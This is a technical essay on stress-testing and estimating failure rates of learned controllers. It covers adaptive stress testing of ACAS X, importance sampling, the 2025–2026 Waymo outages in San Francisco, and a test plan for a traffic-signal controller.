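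The same policy is perfectly robust in the first row and fails in the other two. The worst case is the same in the second and third rows, although random errors are three times as dangerous in the third. If ε is very large, the car is safe only if it never merges.

A claim of worst-case robustness therefore means little without the value of ε and a reason for choosing it. The on-ramp paper gives no number for ε, but the adversary's average error of 9.1 metres, about two car lengths, suggests that ε was large. Shi and colleagues justify a limit because larger errors are easy to detect, which is reasonable for a sudden jump but less so for a slow drift. Testing the policy at several values of ε would show where it begins to fail. Kraske and colleagues calculate something close to this for small problems.

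The kinds of error in the set matter as much as their size. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents trained against tiny changes to individual pixels. Their scores collapsed over a range of brightness changes that barely affected an ordinary agent's score. In one game, blurring the image ruined the ordinary agent's score but left one of the adversarially trained agents almost unharmed. The corresponding test for the on-ramp would be to delete a neighbour from a vehicle's observations, an error that the permitted set excludes at any value of ε.

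## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested an aircraft collision avoidance system with an adversary that searches for the most probable way to bring aircraft dangerously close, unlike the on-ramp adversary, which could use any error up to a fixed size, however improbable. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling found none in the same computing time. Such a search shows how a system can fail, but estimating how often it fails requires a further method, importance sampling, and usually many more test runs.

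### Advice computed in advance

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, uses hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of advice optimised by computer. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the calculation. The designers write down a probability model of how the aircraft will move and how the pilots will respond. They give a near collision a large cost, and alerts and reversals of advice small ones. The computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state s and each piece of advice a, it calculates

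cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from there on. It stores the cheapest advice for every state, then moves one step further back. The problem has up to ten million states, and in 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

Reinforcement learning also aims for the lowest expected cost, but it learns from sampled experience, so a learned policy can perform poorly in situations that were rare in training. The ACAS X table covers every state in the model, however rare, because it is calculated directly from the probabilities, but this requires someone to write out P in full. ACAS X also allows for uncertain sensors. Every second, it calculates the probability of each state from the sensor readings and uses these probabilities to choose from the table.

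Both kinds of controller depend on the model behind them. In a simplified version of ACAS X, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so the optimal system gives no advice in the last five seconds before a collision. The real model includes a range of delays, but it did not explicitly include approaches to parallel runways. On those approaches, the 2012 prototype issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, although it issued 40 per cent fewer overall.

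### An agent that looks for the likeliest failure

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one set of almost six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had about one near mid-air collision per 5,700 encounters. At that rate, random testing spends nearly all its time on encounters that end safely.

Adaptive stress testing adds a second agent to the simulation. At each step t, this agent picks a disturbance x(t), which can be anything that the simulator treats as random, such as sensor noise, a pilot's response time or a sudden turn. The simulator's model gives each disturbance a probability density p(x(t) | s(t)). The agent tries to maximise

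log p(x(0) | s(0)) + log p(x(1) | s(1)) + … + log p(x(T−1) | s(T−1)),

on the condition that the path ends in a near collision at step T. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best path is the most likely one that ends in failure.

To turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, Lee and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

- At each step, the agent receives log p(x(t) | s(t)), so improbable disturbances cost more.
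- If the path ends in a near collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the path ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough that an ordinary safe flight never scores higher than an improbable near collision.

The third part, the miss distance, was added to correct a problem with the original 2015 formulation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues describe that formulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Every safe path scored minus infinity, so a miss by 600 feet scored the same as a miss by five miles, and the search was little better than random until it happened on a failure. Including the distance guides the search toward paths where the aircraft pass closer together.

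The aviation authority supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state is hidden. At each step, the agent therefore picks only a *seed*, the number that sets the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same flight, so the agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds also avoids the need to control the separate sensor, aircraft and pilot models directly.

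The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seeds tried so far. Each simulated flight has four stages:

1. The agent follows the tree, preferring seeds that have led to high rewards but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It completes the flight with random seeds.
4. It uses the total reward to update the value of each choice along the way.

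After a set number of flights, usually 2,000 for two aircraft, it returns the best one.

Searching over seeds hardly ever produces very rare sensor faults, because each new seed draws a disturbance from its ordinary distribution. A search of 2,000 flights of 50 steps makes at most 100,000 draws, so a fault that begins once in a million steps would appear in at most about 10 per cent of searches. An engineer testing rare faults should let the agent choose them directly and penalise each choice according to the logarithm of its probability.

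### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In each of the other encounters, the search may have missed a near collision, or none may have been possible from that starting position.

These results provide no evidence about faulty sensors. The method allows for sensor noise and slow pilots, but in these experiments the sensors had no noise, and pilots always followed the first advice after five seconds and later changes after three. The agent controlled only the pilots' own manoeuvres, so many of the near collisions involved strange flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the advice before starting to follow it.

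The three-aircraft tests revealed a more useful failure. Aircraft with ACAS X coordinate in pairs, and in some encounters all three received contradictory messages, so the system advised all of them to keep the same vertical speed. They converged while following this advice. The developers already knew about this flaw, which confirms that the search can find real design problems.

Random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft comparison, which is surprising given the rate of one in 5,700. Lee and colleagues report the computing time but not the number of random flights. If they ran 2,000 per encounter, as in the main tree search, there would have been about 35 near collisions at that rate. But official safety evaluations include sensor noise and altimeter errors, while this experiment had neither and used only 100 starting positions. The tree search was clearly better here,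 but random sampling will not always do so badly.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for failures that occurred in only one of them. They searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39 paths from 22 encounters. The number of encounters is the better measure, because several paths from the same encounter may be nearly identical. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerted later than TCAS, though alerting later also helps it avoid unnecessary alerts.

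The same method could search for mornings on which a learned traffic signal causes gridlock but a fixed timetable does not.

### One long outage or two short ones

Suppose a traffic detector fails with probability 0.001 at each ten-second step and, after failing, recovers with probability 0.05 per step. An outage lasts more than 60 steps, or ten minutes, with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Suppose also that the road has no spare capacity, so the queue from one outage remains when the next begins, and that 60 faulty steps in an hour cause gridlock.

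The search could produce these 60 steps as one outage or as two outages of 30 steps each. The next table adds up the log-probabilities in each case for an hour of 360 steps that begins and ends with a working detector.

| Event | One outage | Two outages |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | −6.9 | −13.8 |
| Fault continues | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Detector recovers | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Detector keeps working | −0.3 | −0.3 |
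| Total | −13.2 | −23.1 |

The path with one outage is about 19,000 times as likely. Starting a fault subtracts 6.9 points and prolonging it by a step subtracts only 0.05, so the agent will usually prolong an outage instead of starting another.

But there are far more ways to have two outages. A single outage of 60 steps can occur at 299 positions in the hour. Two outages totaling 60 steps can vary in length and position, which gives about 2.6 million combinations. Summed over all the paths, the probability of one outage is only about twice that of two.

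An engineer who saw only the most likely path might fix the response to long outages and assume the problem was nearly solved. In this example, about a third of the one- and two-outage failures would remain. The most likely path is a good place to start debugging, but it may not show the most common kind of failure.

The densities in the aircraft study have a similar limitation. One near-collision path had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This can be compared with the densities of other paths from the same model, but it is not the probability of a near collision.

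### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability model of the disturbances and a measure of how close a run came to failure. Sometimes the only result is pass or fail, and a well-trained policy almost always passes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, handled this by using failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker.

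One of their tasks was to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on as many random episodes as it had trained on would have had a more than 5 per cent chance of finding no falls.

The training log, however, contained many falls by earlier versions of the policy. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the log to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished policy, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

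| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a simulated track | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |

The figures are medians over five policies. When the time to train the predictor is included, the reduction in computing time falls to a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid. That still shortened the humanoid test from about three days to little more than an hour.

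The method works only if weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to the final policy's failures. The predictor needs to rank the starting positions correctly, even if its failure rates are all ten times too high. But if training removes the old weaknesses and creates new ones, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong starting positions. Similarly, if a traffic policy is trained with perfect detectors, a predictor trained on its log has no examples of how the policy handles sensor faults such as dead detectors.

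Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who developed the testing method *DreamTest*, give an idea of how quickly a training log becomes outdated. When they reran logged cases with the final policy, the result changed in 2 per cent of cases for a parking task, 8 per cent for a humanoid and 10 per cent for a small driving simulator. Failures were rare in the parking task, so even a 2 per cent change affected most of the original failures. About 118 of the rerun cases had originally failed, and 71 of these now passed. Another 20 cases that had originally passed now failed. Some results may have changed by chance, but anyone using old failures to choose tests should rerun a sample with the final policy first.

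### Search-based testing in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive stress testing and the failure predictor are both forms of *search-based testing*, which *Gimitest* (2026) describes as using results from earlier runs to guide the search for situations in which the policy fails. Recent work has mostly tried to find more failures with fewer runs.

*DreamTest* uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts an episode step by step. It predicts many possible episodes, then uses the real simulator to run those most likely to fail. With 50 simulator runs per test, its best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best rival predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

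Imagining the episode mattered most in driving, where trouble can develop over time. It made no clear difference for the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls. Detector outages and demand surges are more like the driving task, because they leave a queue that can cause a failure much later.

Xu and colleagues took the important precaution of counting only failures that were not already in the training log. In one driving test, a search that started from known failures produced about 37 failures per 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact repeats, so the total would be a nearly useless measure of how well the search finds new failures.

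Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address the lack of useful signals from successful runs. In a standard pole-balancing task, every success earns the same reward, so a search guided by reward can't distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one. Minus infinity caused the same problem in the first aircraft search. Their method instead tests difficult situations first, such as those with a higher starting speed, and spreads the remaining tests widely because a policy can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. It needed less than half as much testing as random testing.

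For physical systems, even 50 runs can be expensive. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper proxy system to choose tests for the real target, and corrects the proxy's predictions as target results arrive. This method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling in driving, object handling and four-legged walking. The gain is much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving for the humanoid, but that figure measures the search for a first, very rare failure, which leaves far more room for improvement than finding more failures within a fixed budget.

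These tools mostly vary the starting situation. To test a controller for faults and surges, an engineer could also vary the affected sensor, the type, start and length of the fault, and the start and size of the surge. The search could then look for harmful combinations of faults and surges.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search deliberately runs difficult cases too often, so the share of its runs that fail says little about normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

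estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ W(i) C(i),  W(i) = p(x(i)) / q(x(i))

Here n is the number of runs, and C(i) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The weight W(i) compares how often situation x(i) occurs in normal use (p) with how often the test selects it (q).

Suppose one hour in 1,000 is hard because a long detector outage coincides with a surge. The controller fails in 20 per cent of hard hours and in 0.001 per cent of ordinary ones, so its true failure rate is 0.021 per cent. In 1,000 random test hours, an engineer would expect 0.2 failures. A test that makes half of its hours hard gives much more information:

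| Type of hour | Share in normal use | Share in the test | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0.005 |

Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 10 per cent, almost 500 times too high. With weights, the 100 failures in hard hours give an estimate of 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02 per cent, which is close to the true rate.

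The estimate is correct on average only if the test can select every situation in which the controller might fail. If the engineer never tests ordinary hours, the estimate leaves out any failures that occur in them. That would hardly matter here, but in practice the engineer doesn't know in advance which hours are safe.

Large weights also let a single failure distort the estimate. In about one test in 200, an ordinary hour will fail and raise the estimate from 0.02 to about 0.22 per cent. In the other tests, the estimate is usually slightly too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. If their predictor gives a dangerous starting position too low a score, a limited number of runs will often underestimate the failure rate.

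They show that testing is most efficient when situations are selected in proportion to p multiplied by the square root of their failure probability. If two starting positions are equally common but one is four times as likely to fail, it should therefore be tested twice as often. Using their predictor in place of the true probabilities, they estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence.

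| Task | Runs with random testing | Runs with importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | about 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

For the humanoid, finding one failure took 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing, but estimating the failure rate took only 34 times fewer. The reduction was smaller because estimating the rate requires covering all the important weaknesses, while finding a failure requires only one.

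An estimate also helps in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After a long random test, 36 had never fallen, so the test could not rank them. Using importance sampling, they identified one that was more than three times as reliable as a random choice among the 36.

Weights become harder to control when the test changes disturbances throughout a run. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) multiply the weights of the steps and warn that the product can become very large. If a test makes each of 50 disturbances half as likely as normal, the run's weight is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, and a single failure outweighs all the other results.

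One remedy is to search for dangerous regions first and then mix tests from those regions with tests from normal use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for starting states. If 10 per cent of runs follow the normal distribution from start to finish, no weight can exceed 10. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also uses weights to recover the normal failure rate. Its weights differ by category of test, much like those for the hard and ordinary hours above.

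No choice of tests can correct a wrong value of p. If hard hours make up 1 per cent of normal use instead of the assumed 0.1 per cent, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. The engineer therefore needs records of how often sensors fail, how long they stay broken, and how often these faults coincide with heavy demand.

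## Robotaxis in San Francisco: power cuts and holiday traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis owned by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The taxis crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and too many requests arrived at once. A check that works well for one car can block streets when hundreds of cars need it in the same hour. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's taxis got stuck in traffic around a fireworks show, and some ran out of battery power. The causes of the July jam are less clear.

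### The power cut of December 2025

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The power cut caused a surge in these requests to the remote staff. It was not a sensor fault, because the lights really were dark.

California's Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that regulate robotaxis, asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo (2026) replied on 30 January. The city gave its own account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this sequence:

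| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the electrical substation that caused the outage and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
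| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo writes that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But city records show that firefighters had to move the car at the substation before 5 p.m., and that dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency hotline at about 3 p.m. Waymo doesn't explain why requests jumped five hours after the first lights went out. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m. and traffic was heavy. Either may have increased the cars' uncertainty, but this is a guess.

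Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

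The city identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its staff were too busy to record every case, but acknowledges that it can't fully distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, probably because the cars still had to park or return to their depots through the same streets.

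### What 7,000 crossings show

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is strong evidence that they could usually handle a dark signal. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. If none of the crossings ended in a collision, and each was an independent trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about one in 2,300 crossings.

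Axios reported on research in which Waymo's safety advantage ranged from 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco to 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Crash statistics rarely include stopped cars, so a fleet can crash less often than other cars and still seriously obstruct traffic on a few days a year.

The figure of 7,000 does not show how many crossings needed a person's confirmation or how long the cars waited, so a crossing after a ten-minute wait counts the same as one after three seconds.

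### When every car asks at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo has not published how many requests they receive or how long each one takes, so the calculation below is illustrative and assumes every figure except the numbers of assistants and cars.

Suppose each request occupies one assistant for one minute, and the fleet normally makes 40 requests a minute. Then 40 of the 70 assistants are busy on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, the chance that more than 70 need it at any moment is below one in 100,000. A company that looked only at ordinary days would conclude it had plenty of staff.

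In a power cut, the cars no longer need help independently. Suppose the dark signals add between 20 and 60 requests a minute, and the assistants answer all requests in order of arrival. They can answer 70 a minute, so after 20 minutes a new request has to wait

(total requests per minute − 70) × 20 / 70 minutes.

| Extra requests per minute | Total per minute | Requests waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for a new request |
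|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20 | 60 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 40 | 80 | 200 | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 100 | 600 | 9 minutes |

An extra 20 requests a minute make almost no difference, but an extra 40 create a three-minute wait, which is longer than the two minutes that the commission counts as a stoppage.

If all the real crossings took place between noon and the suspension of service, they averaged about 20 a minute. On these assumptions, the assistants could have kept up with that rate even if every crossing had required confirmation. A backlog would have formed only with a sharp peak, longer requests or fewer available staff. A sharp peak fits Waymo's account of several manageable hours followed by a sudden rise.

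The calculation leaves out how waiting cars affect traffic. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Each blocked car may also send its own request, so real delays could grow faster than those in the table.

Adding staff would help only if they could still connect to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections.

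The other backups were also strained. Waymo's facilities lost power just as the company needed to bring cars back. The city's emergency operators received 3,978 calls instead of the usual 2,785, so police and firefighters had less time to move stopped cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed the remote assistants.

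This was a common-cause failure, because one power cut strained remote assistance, the hotline, the depots and the emergency crews. Each might have been an adequate backup if the others had been working normally.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. According to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* (2026), some drivers were still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m.

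Counts of the stuck Waymo cars vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and quotes a witness who saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 blocked parking for hours in the only parking area for the show. Waymo referred to "several" vehicles.

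The accounts also differ on the cause. Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some batteries (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled even before the show began, and later stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. Both can be true, since cars trapped in a traffic jam make it worse.

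Nobody has published data that would separate the two effects. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. Streetsblog SF's opinion article *Lack of good transit is the real culprit* (2026) instead blames poor public transport near the bridge. Passengers boarded the city's buses and trains 41,000 more times than on the previous Fourth of July, and some trips took two to three times as long as usual.

As in December, waiting was a reasonable choice for a single car, because standing still in a short jam uses little power and causes little trouble. But if dozens of cars wait for hours, some run out of power and can't leave even when the road clears. They need a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

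Remote assistance may also have failed again. Many people in the area lost phone service, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. But Waymo didn't mention a backlog of requests that night in its statements, so the backlog that helped explain the December failure is only a possible cause in July. Police and firefighters can normally take control of a stopped car, but the mayor wrote in a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) that reports indicated these manual overrides had not worked as designed.

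### What the authorities asked for

After the power cut, the city asked the state to require companies to scale their emergency plans to the size of their fleets, hold joint exercises with local agencies, and report where their cars stop and for how long. Waymo had argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rule-making.

The July letter went further. According to the summary in *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026), Lurie wanted companies to demonstrate four abilities before they operate at major events: preventing cars from remaining stranded in traffic lanes, adjusting operations in real time, keeping local agencies informed, and proving their readiness in tests rather than on live streets. The city had coordinated with Waymo before the fireworks, but this did not prevent the obstruction. The city can't impose such standards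 itself because the state regulates driverless cars.

A week before the letter, the head of the federal road safety agency urged the whole industry to improve. He described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, but did not name a company.

### What changed, and the November floods

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out. Cars in a marked district send fewer requests, because one decision about the district replaces hundreds of separate ones. This addresses the cause of the December backlog. In the illustrative table, cutting the extra requests from 40 a minute to 20 removes the three-minute wait without new staff.

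The change has a drawback if the confirmations sometimes caught mistakes. A car that asks for confirmation less often relies more on its own judgement, which can be dangerous when it is overconfident. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, mentions that a fault earlier in 2026 caused Waymo cars in San Antonio to drive into deeply flooded streets.

The July jam and the November storms were not power cuts, so they don't test the district marking. They do give some evidence about whether the company acts early enough when conditions get worse. In October, the city kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of a large area during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. Officials cited the lessons of July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*

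On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service again five days later, this time before the expected rain and unusually high tides arrived.

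Removing cars in advance leaves fewer that can get stuck or need help. The November disruption looks much smaller than the one in December, but the comparison is weak because it sets press reports of a few cars against Waymo's complete log of long stops. The method also requires warning, which forecasters can give for a storm, but the December power cut came without notice, as would an earthquake.

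Pausing puts the robotaxis in a safe state, but it isn't fault tolerance because the service stops. Stopping matters more as people come to depend on the service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions could help in the short term, but a hospital technician still has to get to work.

### What outsiders can't check

Waymo initially treated its figures on stopped cars as confidential but released the totals three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. Its representatives also didn't expect the number of remote staff to be a problem in a future emergency, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). They may be right if the district marking removes enough requests, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the request rate. Such secrecy is common in the industry. US Senator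 Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

The driving software is even harder to assess. Waymo's account of the power cut describes what the cars did, but not whether a trained neural network or a hand-written rule triggers their requests for confirmation. The account also omits whether the company had ever simulated a blackout across a large part of a city. The events therefore provide little evidence about whether different training would have prevented the backlog.

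The most useful missing record is a log of the confirmation requests made between five and six o'clock on 20 December, showing when each was answered and whether the assistant agreed with the car's plan. If the assistants almost always agreed, Waymo could probably drop most of the checks at little risk. If they often overruled the cars, fewer checks would reduce congestion but make crossings more dangerous.

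## Checking a robustness claim before deployment

A city that wants a learned traffic-signal controller can ask for proof of readiness before installing it, whereas San Francisco's officials asked for such proof after robotaxis had already blocked their streets. The test plan below covers one junction and uses illustrative numbers. Simulation can measure a failure rate precisely and cheaply, but the result can be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate or if faults and surges coincide more often than the city assumes. From December 2027, EU law will require suppliers of some traffic controllers to test them against a numerical threshold that the suppliers choose.

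### A claim that a test can refute

The example junction has four approaches with three lanes each, and one detector per lane. In the morning rush, 40 cars arrive each minute and the junction can serve 50. "Robust to sensor failure" is too vague to check, but the following claim can fail a test:

| Part of the claim | Limit |
|---|---|
| Fault types | False zero, stuck reading, count at half the true value, random noise, constant false call, reading one minute late |
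| Length of fault | Up to four hours |
| Sensors affected | Up to three of the twelve, including all three on one approach |
| Surge | 60 cars a minute instead of 40, for 20 minutes |
| Acceptable loss | In ordinary traffic, average delay at most 20 per cent higher than on the same morning without the fault |
| Longest wait for green | Three minutes, for any lane with a car in it |
| Recovery | Queues back to normal within 60 minutes of the end of the surge, even if the sensors are still faulty |
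| Failure rate | Fewer than one morning in 1,000 breaks the limit on waiting for green or on recovery |

A real claim would also cover pedestrians and buses.

The limit on waiting for green is separate from the limit on average delay because a sensor that falsely reads zero can leave a side street without green while the average still looks good. Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to make a service target one term in a weighted score, because the system has to meet the target whatever it saves elsewhere.

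The recovery limit has to be achievable. The next table applies the queue arithmetic from the first section to a fault that lowers the number of cars the junction can serve during and after the surge.

| Cars served per minute | Largest backlog | Minutes to clear it | Total waiting (car-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no fault) | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 48 | 240 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 45 | 300 | 60 | 12,000 |

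Even a perfect controller needs 20 minutes, so no controller could meet a limit of 15. A limit of 30 minutes allows a 4 per cent loss of capacity, and a limit of 60 minutes allows 10 per cent. A 10 per cent loss triples the total waiting, so the 20 per cent limit on extra delay applies only in ordinary traffic.

### The test grid

The tester combines every level of each factor with every level of the others:

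| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fault type | The six types in the claim | 6 |
| Length | 5 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours | 3 |
| Sensors | One, three on one approach, three on different approaches | 3 |
| Demand and timing | Quiet morning, ordinary rush hour, or a surge with the fault starting ten minutes before it, halfway through it or as it ends | 5 |

This gives 270 combinations, plus three without faults (a quiet morning, a rush hour and a surge). With 30 runs of each, the learned controller and its comparator each complete 8,190 simulated mornings. If a morning lasts six hours and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, all the runs together take about a day on 40 processors. The grid uses fixed fault lengths because random bursts like those in the 2019 study would hardly ever last four hours. Testers can then search for likely failures at combinations between the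 grid's levels.

Each run has to last long enough to show the recovery. Nguyen and colleagues simulated random incidents in which a blockage could begin as late as 20 minutes before the end of the simulation. Blockages lasted about 34 minutes on average, so some runs must have ended before the road reopened.

The fault also has to start at the same second for both controllers. Nguyen and colleagues first tried to create incidents by making simulated cars collide, but the start time then depended on when a car arrived. They switched to placing stationary vehicles on the road at a set time. Sensor faults are easier to time because the software can corrupt the readings directly.

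Developers may train the controller on false zeros, stuck readings, half counts and noise. The tester holds back constant calls and late readings to see how the policy handles unfamiliar faults. The constant call is a demanding test because it reports cars that don't exist, while false zeros and half counts hide cars. If the controller passes on the four familiar types and fails on the other two, the city could still accept it with a robustness claim limited to those four. Developers may then reasonably want to train on the faults that caused the failure, but the tester will need new unfamiliar faults for the next test.

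The policy stays frozen throughout the test, and any retraining restarts the test. The baseline is the actuated controller the city would otherwise use, tuned for this junction. It receives the same arrivals and faulty readings as the policy. It also gets the usual remedy for a dead detector, maximum green in every cycle, but only after the time the city normally takes to notice the fault.

### The worst tenth and the fallback

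Suppose one controller averages 60 seconds of delay every morning, and another averages 50 seconds on nine mornings out of ten and 140 on the tenth. The second has the lower overall average, at 59 seconds, but drivers would probably prefer the first. The tester should therefore report both the overall average and the average over the worst tenth of runs, which here is 60 seconds for the first controller and 140 for the second.

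With 30 runs per combination, the worst tenth is only three runs. Khilji and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their averages by randomly redrawing their 30 pairs 5,000 times (the bootstrap). This method works poorly for the worst tenth, because redrawing can't produce a morning worse than the few bad ones already in the sample. Pooling all 1,350 runs for each fault type gives a worst tenth of 135 runs, enough for a useful comparison between controllers. The pooled worst tenth doesn't represent the worst tenth of real mornings, because the grid includes far more faults and surges than normal use.

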